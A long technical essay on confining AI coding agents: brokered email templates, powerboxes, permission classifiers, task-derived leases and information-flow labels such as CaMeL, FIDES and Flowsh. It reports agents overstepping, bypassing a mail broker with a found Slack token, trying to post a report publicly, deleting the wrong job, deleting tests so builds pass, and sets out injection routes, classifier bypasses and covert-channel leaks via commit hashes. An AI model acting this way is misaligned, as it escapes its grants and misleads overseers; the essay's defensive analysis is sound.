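The importance of this failure depends on how often an agent would be the only honest witness. Large organisations can rarely conceal serious harm without several employees knowing about it, and those employees can report it with far better evidence than an agent has. On present evidence, an internal channel is the better choice for coding agents. Models still invent emails and mistake real websites for exercises, so a company would be rash to let them accuse people through email or the web.

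### The email grant for the failing build

The developer knows in advance who should receive the email and roughly what it should contain, so the launcher can combine a fixed recipient with a template and a short delay:

```text
from:         build-agent@company.example
to:           release-manager@company.example
reply-to:     developer@company.example
subject:      Build 417: {result}
body:         Result: {result}
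              Commit: {commit}
              Cause:  {cause}

result:       supplied by the build server
commit:       supplied by the git proxy
cause:        "missing package", "code", "configuration" or "other"
attachments:  none
messages:     at most 1
delay:        10 minutes; the developer or the agent can cancel
```

A broker holds a `gmail.send` token for the agent's own mailbox and offers the agent a `notify_release_manager` tool, whose only argument is the cause. The broker fetches the result from the build server, so the agent can't report a success that the server did not record. The broker also directs replies to the developer, and the agent never reads them, so a reply can't add instructions to the agent's prompt.

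The agent can't put a customer record in this email or use the tool to write to a customer. It can explain the fix in the commit message, which only people with access to the private repository will see. It can raise anything alarming with the developer in the session, or through the internal channel if the company has set one up.

The developer should also disconnect any Gmail or Slack connector and keep mail and chat services off the sandbox's allowlist. Otherwise the agent could bypass the broker with a token it found, as Opus 4.6 did with Slack.

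The release manager could still receive a misleading message. If the agent makes the build pass by deleting the test that failed, the build server will record a success and the email will report it. The release manager would have to look up the commit by its identifier to find out that the test was deleted.

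## Deciding how much authority a task needs

The grants for the failing build were fairly easy to write because someone already knew what the repair would involve. A launcher that starts hundreds of different tasks a day doesn't have that advantage. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) argues that the least authority a program needs becomes clear only when someone makes a request of it. A company that sets the program's permissions before then has to allow for everything anyone might ask.

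A sandbox with a fixed policy file has this problem, and a program's needs also change as it runs. Adding permissions one at a time through security prompts is no better, because the prompts soon make the program unbearable to use. The paper's slogan is that programs should receive the right amount of authority "just-in-time", instead of excess authority "just-in-case".

### The powerbox

People already tell a program what it needs when they choose a file to open. Miller and colleagues propose that this choice should also grant access to the file. Designers of capability systems call the component that does this a powerbox. It works like this:

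1. The application starts with almost no access. To open a file, it asks the powerbox to show a file dialog.
2. The powerbox runs outside the application with the user's full access, so it can list all the user's files. The application doesn't see the list.
3. The user picks a file.
4. The powerbox gives the application access to that file and no other.

Polaris, a prototype from HP Labs, limited the authority of ordinary Windows programs. It ran Excel in a separate account with access to almost nothing, and when a user opened a spreadsheet, Excel got permission to edit that spreadsheet. Users regularly left macros on, since a malicious spreadsheet could no longer do much damage. They didn't have to answer security prompts, because opening a file, which they would have done anyway, granted the permission.

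The powerbox holds all the user's authority, so a flaw in it exposes everything. The scheme also suits email poorly. Miller and colleagues call the email client the worst case among programs ordinary people use, because it needs a dangerous combination of authorities, and the user has to grant some of them, such as access to a mail server, in advance. A coding agent with several outbound channels needs a similar combination.

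### When the user types a goal

A request such as "Repair the build" doesn't specify a file, host or recipient, so the system has to infer the agent's privileges from instructions that are probably incomplete. If the user sets a second task, the system could clear the agent's context and infer a new policy. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this safe, but the agent loses everything it learned during the first task.

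Even when a request mentions a resource, it may not specify which one the user means. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. With a powerbox, the user would have clicked on the right job.

A launcher can partly recreate the powerbox with a form. The developer picks the repository, the log destination and the recipient from menus, and each choice creates the matching grant. The form doesn't help with needs that appear during the task, such as a package from an unexpected host. The main candidates for deciding on those are the user, a classifier and a policy derived from the task.

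### Asking the user

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit, shell command and network connection. According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew, which it calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or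 more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would, but even the early figure is very low.

Users seem to take more care over larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users presumably rejected some of those plans because the engineering was poor, so the gap doesn't prove that people review plans for safety. But it is a reason to ask a developer to approve one list of proposed grants at the start instead of many separate commands during the task.

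Sandboxing also reduces the number of permission prompts, which fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox that let commands run freely inside the workspace. The remaining prompts matter more because they concern actions that cross the sandbox boundary.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off course. Interrupting works for edits to local files, but the agent will have sent an unwanted email before anyone notices it.

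### Auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks each action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal and VS Code sessions now start in this mode on every plan unless the user or an administrator has chosen another.

Tools that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, skip the classifier. Shell commands, web fetches and connectors go through it. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same action and makes the final decision. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the user again.

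The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and text that a stranger put in a web page never reaches it. But without tool output, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up.

Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions:

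| | 10,000 real tool calls by employees: harmless ones blocked | 52 real overeager actions: missed | 1,000 synthetic data leaks: missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user would approve, so the middle column is the closest match to misjudged unilateral action. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite a branch's history.

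The set of 52 actions also leaves out any that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used 128 tasks whose wording left the permitted targets or the risk unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, of the 253 actions the agent took, auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation and blocked 19.8% of those that didn't. It let through so many unauthorised actions partly because 93 actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones that did.

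These tasks were deliberately harder than ordinary work, and Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that the 1,053 testers saw. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. But those commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how auto mode handles ambiguous ones. Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. That comparison is weaker, because users choose their own mode and the sample contained only sessions that a safety system had flagged.

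In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reran the 128 ambiguous tasks with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and found that their permission checkers work better when given an explicit statement of what the user has authorised. But relying on the user's word also leaves a classifier with a weakness. When *Ajar* (2026) put the instruction for a tool call in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every call in the test, so it would probably have done little to protect an employee who pasted in a phishing prompt.

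Another approach is to judge a command by its effects. The test system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls back any command that the approver blocks. Rollback suits local files better than email.

### IntentCap

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents IntentCap, a system that derives an agent's limits from its task, whereas a classifier judges each action as it comes up. IntentCap issues leases, which are short-lived permissions for one operation on one object, each with a budget and an expiry time.

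Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two selected PDFs and report the result as an issue in a named GitHub repository. IntentCap handles the issue in four steps:

1. A trusted program records the most that the user has authorised, which includes the two files and the repository.
2. A language model proposes a lease for creating one issue and points to the source of each value in it.
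3. A fixed checker, which contains no language model, verifies that the repository's name comes from the user's own words. Text from the PDFs may appear in the body of the issue but can't choose the repository.
4. The agent creates the issue, and the lease expires.

Each field of a lease has a single permitted source. Only the user can supply destinations and approvals. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, tool descriptions supply the interface, and files and tool results supply data. If hidden text in a PDF names an attacker's repository, the checker rejects the lease because the user never mentioned that repository. The same rule catches accidental errors, such as the agent mistaking a table heading for the repository's name.

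Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four public benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on legitimate actions. When they treated all four sources as equally trustworthy, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%), so its ability to refuse unsafe events depends mostly on separating the sources.

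A replay shows that the checker applies its rules correctly, but not how a live agent would cope with them. Zheng and colleagues leave tests of full attacks, delays and adaptive attackers for future work. Like a powerbox, IntentCap also depends on the user to select files and name destinations. The request "Repair the build" names no destination, so the agent would have to ask before it could upload or send anything.

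### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

An agent that only has to summarise an email does not need a tool that sends one. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which hides risky tools until the task needs them and a trusted step has authorised them. Each tool has a description of what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. For risky tools, the description also lists facts that the system must establish first, such as `recipient_confirmed` for `send_email`.

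At every step, the system searches for the sequence of tools with the lowest score that leads to the goal:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The company sets λ according to how many extra steps it will accept to avoid a risk. A single step with a high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ, and four low-risk steps score 4, so the system chooses the longer route once λ exceeds 0.75. The system then shows the agent only the next tools on the chosen route, leaving out any risky tool whose required facts are missing. If no tools remain, it offers one that can establish a missing fact, and if no such tool exists, it stops and calls for a person.

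Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 tasks with 100 simulated tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it. They attacked each of these with three versions of an injected instruction, for 240 trials in total. The test agent was a simple program that followed the injected instruction whenever the risky tool was visible, which is the worst case. With every tool visible, all the attacks succeeded. Showing only the tools the task needed reduced the success rate to 25%. Risk-Aware Causal Gating with λ = 2 reduced it to zero, and the agent still completed every task. Tests with seven language models gave the same two reduced rates.

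The agreement between models is less impressive than it looks, because the 25% is just the 20 tasks out of 80 that Iyer and Babu built with a dangerous shortcut, and no model can call a tool that the system withholds. In a further, more useful test, the injected text could itself mark the recipient as confirmed, and attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. The protection therefore depends on who is allowed to establish such facts.

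The method also does not account for how the agent uses the tools it is given. An agent with permission to answer Dana's email could send the answer to somebody else. A coding agent's shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so the agent couldn't do its work if the shell were hidden, but showing it would leave the agent's authority almost unlimited.

### Dynamic Capability Scoping

A policy can be wrong in two directions. Overshoot means granting a permission that the task doesn't need, and undershoot means withholding one that it does. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, measures both, for a design that combines three limits:

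- a ceiling on what each department's agents may ever hold
- a classifier that predicts from the user's request which of those permissions the task needs
- a list of forbidden combinations, such as reading the database and emailing outsiders

An agent receives a permission only if it passes all three.

Noyan had a language model write 600 requests that employees of an invented software company might make. In a separate pass, a model labelled which of 15 permissions each request needed. A human reviewer then independently labelled 60 of the requests, which gave 688 decisions to compare. Measured against the reviewer's labels, the model had an overshoot of 1.3% and an undershoot of 8.1%. The reviewer then checked the disagreements and judged half of them to be human errors. With those corrected, overshoot fell to 0.2% and undershoot to 4.4%.

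Small error rates for individual permissions add up over a task. If a task needs three permissions and the model has an independent 4.4% chance of omitting each one, the task will lack at least one about 13% of the time. After the corrections, the model had chosen exactly the right set for 85% of the requests.

These figures measure how well a model labelled a dataset, not how a working system performed, since Noyan had not yet trained the classifier. A single reviewer produced the human labels and settled the disagreements. The exercise also showed that some ceilings were too low. In the first run, 46 plausible requests needed a permission that the department's ceiling didn't include. For example, engineers couldn't read email. Noyan reduced the number to 3, mostly by raising the ceilings.

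Noyan admits that the design struggles with open-ended work such as debugging, where an agent discovers what it needs as it goes. The classifier sees only the original request, so for a task like repairing a build, it has to either grant too little and interrupt the work or grant too much from the start.

### Whether a model can limit itself

IntentCap and Dynamic Capability Scoping both use a model to choose limits for a model. One objection is that these limits aren't worth much, because they can contain the same mistake as the action they should prevent. Suppose the agent repairing the build wrongly treats correcting customers' records as part of the job. If someone asks it which permissions it needs, it will include permission to email those customers, and every later check will approve the messages.

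Defenders of these designs reply that a fixed limit caps the authority a model can propose. In IntentCap, a lease can only narrow what the user authorised. In Noyan's design, even the worst prediction can only restore authority up to the department's ceiling, minus the forbidden combinations. Because the model can only reduce authority below the cap, its mistakes may spoil the work but can't take the agent beyond that cap.

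The reply is correct, but its strength depends on the cap. IntentCap would refuse the email to the customers because the developer never named them, whereas a department's ceiling might well permit it. Noyan describes an engineering agent that needs one permission to summarise a page but whose ceiling allows twelve other tools. The model's judgement is the only protection against misuse of permissions that the ceiling allows but the task doesn't need, so the objection still applies to them.

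It helps a little to set permissions early and to keep that decision separate from the agent. In AC4A, one of the defences that *Ajar* tests, a model writes the permission once, before the agent proposes any call, and a separate program enforces it. Text that the agent reads later can't widen the permission, though if the model misread the request, the permission will contain that mistake. Noyan's classifier is separate from the agent, so the agent doesn't specify its own needs. But a second model may misread the request in the same way, so a cap written by a person helps more.

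### What the cyber agencies ask for

In joint guidance published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its overseas partners advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026). They also call strict adherence to least privilege critical. In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre again urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents (Mascellino, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026).

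The agencies warn in particular against checking permissions only once, when a system starts. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments without setting off alarms. A company can still set an agent's permissions at the start of a task, as long as it checks each action against them and can revoke them.

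Read literally, the advice about non-sensitive tasks rules out using the agent to fix the failing build, because the repository holds customer records and a token that gives access to the whole account. The company could make the task less sensitive by replacing the records with invented ones and removing the token before the agent starts. Later checks would also not need to detect customer records.

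### Deciding for the failing build

The developer can set most of the build agent's authority before the agent starts. A saved template for build repairs supplies the package registry and the log destination, and the developer picks the repository and the release manager from menus. A model may suggest removing grants this repair doesn't need, but it can't add any. Auto mode can then review what the agent does within those limits.

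That leaves the needs nobody foresaw. Suppose a package tries to download a file from github.com during installation and the proxy refuses. The agent can ask for more access, and the launcher shows the developer a request like this:

```text
command:      npm install image-tools
wants:        github.com
for:          this command only
also allows:  sending data to any GitHub account
```

The launcher writes all four lines of the request itself, taking the last from the company's note on the domain. It leaves out the agent's explanation, for the same reason auto mode hides such explanations from its classifier. The developer may see one or two of these requests in a session instead of a hundred, so there is a fair chance the developer will read them.

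A request for more authority that arrives when nobody is at work should wait. If the template granted too little, the build stays broken until someone arrives. For most companies, a late build does much less harm than a leak of customer records, so the template should start narrow. The company can widen it when the same request keeps coming back.

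## Limiting what information a permitted channel carries

A template can fix which channels the build agent gets, but the agent still chooses what to send through them. Suppose the agent is allowed to read customer records, because the tests use them, and to email the release manager. Both permissions are reasonable, but together they let the agent email the records to the release manager, who shouldn't see them.

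Access control determines who may read a file or use a channel, while information flow control determines where data may go after someone has read it. If an agent is allowed to read a file and to send email, a system that checks only access would let it email the file's contents. In case studies of attacks on the coding agents Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, Christodorescu and colleagues found failures of both least privilege and information flow.

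### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs another person's program on private data. The customer can keep the program away from all his other files, but will find it harder to stop the program from passing the data it does receive to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves no evidence.

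Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as a program writing to a file in its owner's directory or sending the owner a message. The program could also hide data in the bill for its services. More subtly, it could vary how heavily it uses the disk, and another program could detect the signal as changes in the computer's speed. Lampson called this a covert channel because it was not intended to carry information. Channels that are intended to, such as email and file uploads, are called overt.

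Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson considered this impractical. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything that goes into the program's channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill himself from published prices. The email template for the failing build limits the agent in a similar way. The agent chooses only the cause, from four options, and that choice can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

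The agent can also partly control the commit identifier in the email, which git computes from the commit's contents. By trying about a million commit messages, it could make the identifier begin with five characters of its choice, which would carry another 20 bits. At that rate, sending one 500-byte customer record would take about 180 repairs. Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as an easier alternative to closing it, and here the limit is probably low enough.

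A covert channel also needs a recipient who knows the code. An agent that misjudges a situation isn't trying to hide anything and would put the record in the email, so overt channels matter much more for misjudged unilateral actions.

### Limits on combinations of grants

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposes a test that doesn't require tracking data. He warns against any agent that combines three things:

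- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

If an agent can read an attacker's text, access private data, and send information out, the text can get the agent to fetch the data and send it out. GitHub's MCP connector gave agents all three abilities. An agent could read a public issue that an attacker had written, open private repositories, and reveal their contents in a pull request.

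Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's example coding agent can access and change production systems, so the company filters everything the agent reads by author to keep out untrusted text.

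Useful coding work often needs private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel together. Repairing a build, for example, involves reading a private repository, reading error messages printed by a stranger's package, and pushing to the code host. Replacing customer records with invented ones would help, but the company's source code would still be private. Filtering inputs by author could remove the error messages that the agent needs to read.

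Meta's partial answer is to let an agent change configuration during a session. It could browse the internet without access to private data, then lose outside communication before it opens internal systems. This suits a task that begins with research, but the build agent has to push its fix after reading the code, so the remaining option is human approval. However, most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

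The Rule of Two also concerns only prompt injection, and Meta acknowledges that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. The deletion at PocketOS involved no attacker, and an agent with only trusted inputs could do the same thing while obeying the rule.

### Labels on data

Labels apply the same idea to individual pieces of data instead of whole sessions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how this works:

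1. A program outside the model labels the data that each tool returns. The label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data and who may read it.
2. The labels pass to whatever anyone computes from the data. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs was untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result: readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).
3. Before a tool call runs, the program checks its labels. It can require that no untrusted data influenced the choice of action, that every recipient may read what the call sends, or both.

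In the basic version, a model's output inherits the labels of everything in its context, because it is hard to tell which parts influenced the output.

Suppose the company had given the build agent a looser email grant than the template, one that let it write freely to the developer, the release manager and an outside contractor. All three may read the source code. Of the three, only the developer may read the customer records. The agent's context then changes as follows:

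| The agent reads | Could an outsider have influenced its context? | Who may receive its free text? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | No | All three |
| The source code | No | All three |
| An error message from a package | Yes | All three |
| The customer records | Yes | The developer |

After the last step, the mail broker blocks free text to the release manager and the contractor. It would also block an email to a customer about an impossible date of birth, even if the grant had allowed the agent to write to customers and nobody had foreseen that mistake. But it would also block a message to the release manager that said only "Build fixed", because the label depends on what the agent has read, not on what it wrote. The company could let the agent fall back on the template in this case, since a choice among four causes reveals little.

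If the company applies step 3's check that the context is trusted without also requiring the check on readers, an agent that has read customer records but nothing from outside may send those records to anyone. Costa and colleagues reason that a disclosure from a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. That assumption is reasonable against prompt injection but fails for misjudged unilateral actions, so a company worried about those needs the check on readers every time.

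### CaMeL

An agent that directly reads untrusted text carries that text's label from then on. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, avoids this by having a model write the plan before any untrusted text arrives. CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In that design, a privileged model sees the user's request and controls the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

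CaMeL's developers found a gap in the earlier design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, but text in them can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, so the agent follows the correct plan and still sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL therefore also tracks the data. The privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. If the developer asked the agent to tell whoever last changed the failing test which package is missing, the plan might be:

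```python
log = read_test_log()
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Who last changed the failing test?", log, EmailAddress)
package = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which package is missing?", log, str)
send_email(to=address, body="Missing package: " + package)
```

An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they are labels on data, not references that authorise the use of something. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) states that the interpreter checks a policy at each tool call. The policy is a Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels.

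In this plan, `address` came from a log that a stranger's package may have influenced, so a sensible policy would refuse the email or ask the developer to confirm the recipient. The policy could still allow `package` in the body if the recipient is allowed to read the log. An injection in the log can change either value, but it can't add a step to the plan.

In passages quoted by Willison, CaMeL's developers say that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, but that prompt injection as a whole remains unsolved. One reason they give is that users have to write and maintain the policies. The policy checks also mean that the agent completes fewer tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halves CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The paper's own agent, with its checks always on, did about as well on these tasks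 as CaMeL with its checks off, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program might set a variable `rich` to true, then change it to false if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels `rich` as secret even though its value reveals information about the balance. CaMeL can then allow an email that depends on `rich`. Code outside the interpreter also retries blocked plans without tracking what the retries reveal, so repeated runs could leak a secret one bit at a time. These are covert channels of the kind Lampson described, and they are much less urgent than an email containing the whole record.

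Planning in advance suits office tasks better than debugging. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing that output, so developers had to add the exact output format to every tool description. This is fairly easy for a fixed set of tools, but a shell command can print almost anything. When repairing a build, the right next step also depends on the error message. The plan could include a branch for each likely error, but many builds fail for reasons nobody anticipated.

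### FIDES

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, lets the agent plan one step at a time. When a tool returns data that would add restrictions to the agent's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or read its contents and accept the restrictions.

The agent can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. For example, the build agent could ask whether the log reports a missing package and allow only yes or no. The answer carries one bit, so a policy may let the agent act on it even though the log is untrusted. This makes FIDES more flexible than a plan fixed in advance.

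Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, comparing it with a basic agent that puts all data straight into its context. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
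|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's on average, and 16 points higher with OpenAI's o1, which handled the variables better. Current models are far stronger than o1, so they would probably fail fewer tasks through confusion about variables. They would still fail tasks that the policy blocks by design. Many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES prevents if the file is untrusted. Coding agents routinely follow instructions in files, such as a package's installation notes.

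### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, lets the agent read untrusted text but strictly limits how that text can influence an action. A gate outside the model requires three kinds of authority before a tool runs:

- Authority for each important field, such as the tool, file path or recipient. A test log may supply the path of a failing file once trusted code has validated it, but it may not choose the tool.
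- Authority for the exact effect. For a code change, this covers the starting commit and the precise difference the change would make to the repository.
- Authority for the call itself, including whether it should happen now and how often the agent may retry it.

All three must refer to the same action, so an agent can't get approval for one patch and then apply another. This goes further than AgentCap's checks on where individual arguments came from.

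Santos-Grueiro ran 400 code-repository tasks and observed no unauthorised action. The agents safely completed 231 of them (58%). Of the rest, 73 failed because the system could not parse the model's output and 61 because nothing authorised the effect. In the other 35, the agent carried out an authorised action that did not complete the task. The gate can't detect this last kind of failure because it checks only that an effect is authorised.

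The design also doesn't label data as secret. An agent may quote untrusted text in a comment as plain data, so it could post a log line containing a customer's record. To prevent this, a company would have to add a check that the comment's readers are allowed to see the quoted text.

### Measurements on coding tasks

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES assume each tool has a clear meaning, such as sending email. A shell command might read, write or send almost anything. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to the shell by watching which files a command opens and which hosts it contacts. It combines the labels of those files and hosts into one label for the whole command, then attaches that label to the command's output and every file the command changes. These labels stay with the files across sessions.

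Flowsh holds file changes until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows. It checks network requests before they leave because it can't take them back. It checks GET requests too, since a web address can carry data.

Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one setting, each system asked for approval of any action it couldn't guarantee was safe, and an ideal approver granted every legitimate request. In the other, nobody was available to approve anything.

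| System | Completed, with approver | Approvals per completed task | Completed, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% |
| Ordinary sandbox | 64.4% | 10.0 | 64.8% |
| Labels, but not inside the shell | 67.8% | 9.4 | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% |

A stricter sandbox, with read-only files and network access only to package registries, completed about 2% of tasks. Flowsh's main benefit is that it needs fewer approvals. Its policy also caused fewer failures than the completion rates suggest. Of its 86 failed runs with an approver, 21 failed because the prototype stops background processes when a command ends, which better engineering could fix.

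These results are weak evidence about a repository with customer records, because the researchers labelled all the Terminal-Bench files as trusted and public. Their separate set of 17 office and software tasks is a closer match, since some of those tasks combined untrusted text with private data. Flowsh completed 21 of 27 runs that combined the two when it had an approver, but only 6 of 27 without one. It completed all of the other 24 runs. A developer who leaves the build agent running overnight should therefore expect many more blocked tasks than the Terminal-Bench results suggest.

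With no approver, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks on these tasks, while all 51 attacks succeeded against the unrestricted agent. The test was severe because it gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the injected text had reached the model. But the policy allowed any network request from a trusted context, so the tests don't show whether labels stop leaks caused by an agent's own misjudgements. Kim and colleagues note that removing this exemption would catch such leaks, but would require more approvals and leave fewer tasks completed. They did not measure the size of either drawback.

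### When everything carries a label

Flowsh labels a command according to every file it opens, whether or not the contents affect the result. The build's test suite opens the customer records on every run, so every test log would carry their label, even one that contained only a missing-package error. If the log storage company is not allowed to read customer records, Flowsh would block every test log upload.

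The developer could approve each upload, but this risks approval fatigue. Adding the storage company to the permitted readers would end the interruptions but also remove the protection. A trusted program could remove customer data from the log and relax the log's label, but the protection would depend on that program finding every record. Using invented records instead of real ones avoids the problem.

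Labels for websites can be just as coarse. Flowsh gives everything from one host the same label, so a colleague's code and a stranger's comment on GitHub look equally trustworthy. The system could use finer labels if the services provided them.

### False and foolish messages

A message can have correct labels and still be false. The false murder tip in Philadelphia contained no secrets, so a check on who may read the message would have allowed it. A rule against acting on untrusted text might have stopped the tip, because the model had just read a public web page, but the rule would also have blocked every other form in the test. Similarly, an agent that has read only the company's public documentation can email the release manager that a feature works when it doesn't.

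Hiding data can make an agent's judgement worse. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the agent the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions, which an outsider could have written. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without looking at any description. This broke no rule, because the agent had read only trusted data.

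## How far least authority limits the harm

Labels can't make an agent's judgement sound, and neither can narrow grants. The case for least authority is that it puts a ceiling on the harm one bad judgement can do. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent can affect things outside its sandbox only through its grants.
2. The list of grants is complete.
3. Someone knows what each use of a grant can cause, including its effects through other systems.
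4. Each use has a maximum damage.

If all four are true, the harm from one run has an upper bound. For each channel, multiply the number of uses allowed (n) by the worst damage one use can do (d), then add up the channels:

total harm ≤ n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + ... + nₖdₖ

The formula includes neither the agent's reasons nor its instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a warning in the prompt does not reduce what an agent can reach.

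In Miller and Shapiro's object-capability model, the first premise holds by design. The third premise is harder to satisfy because an action's effects have no natural end. A pushed branch may lead to a release, and the release to a customer's loss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines an agent's "blast radius" as whatever one mistake can reach before a new authorisation decision is required. This limit is workable, but it excludes any harm that follows when a person carelessly approves the next step.

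### The bound for the failing build

Suppose the repository holds 50,000 customer records, the company has 40 repositories, and the developer's mail provider allows 2,000 messages a day. Under broad grants, the agent uses the developer's own account. Under narrow grants, it can use one package registry, make one upload of at most 1 MB, push to one branch up to ten times, and send one templated email.

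The narrow web grant also needs limits on the number of requests and the length of each address. Without a cap on requests, its term in the sum would have no upper bound. Suppose the company's proxy allows 2,000 requests, with addresses of at most 250 characters. Each address can then carry about 187 bytes, less than half of a 500-byte record.

Every damage figure below is an assumption: $100 per record made public, $10 per record that reaches one known company, $250,000 per repository published or destroyed, $100,000 for losing older logs, $500 for cleaning up a bad push and $1,000 for a misleading email.

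| Channel | Broad grants | Narrow grants |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | 50,000 records × $100 = $5,000,000 | 2,000 requests × $4 = $8,000 |
| Log upload | Older logs lost = $100,000 | 1 upload × $20,000 = $20,000 |
| Code push | 40 repositories × $250,000 = $10,000,000 | 10 pushes × $500 = $5,000 |
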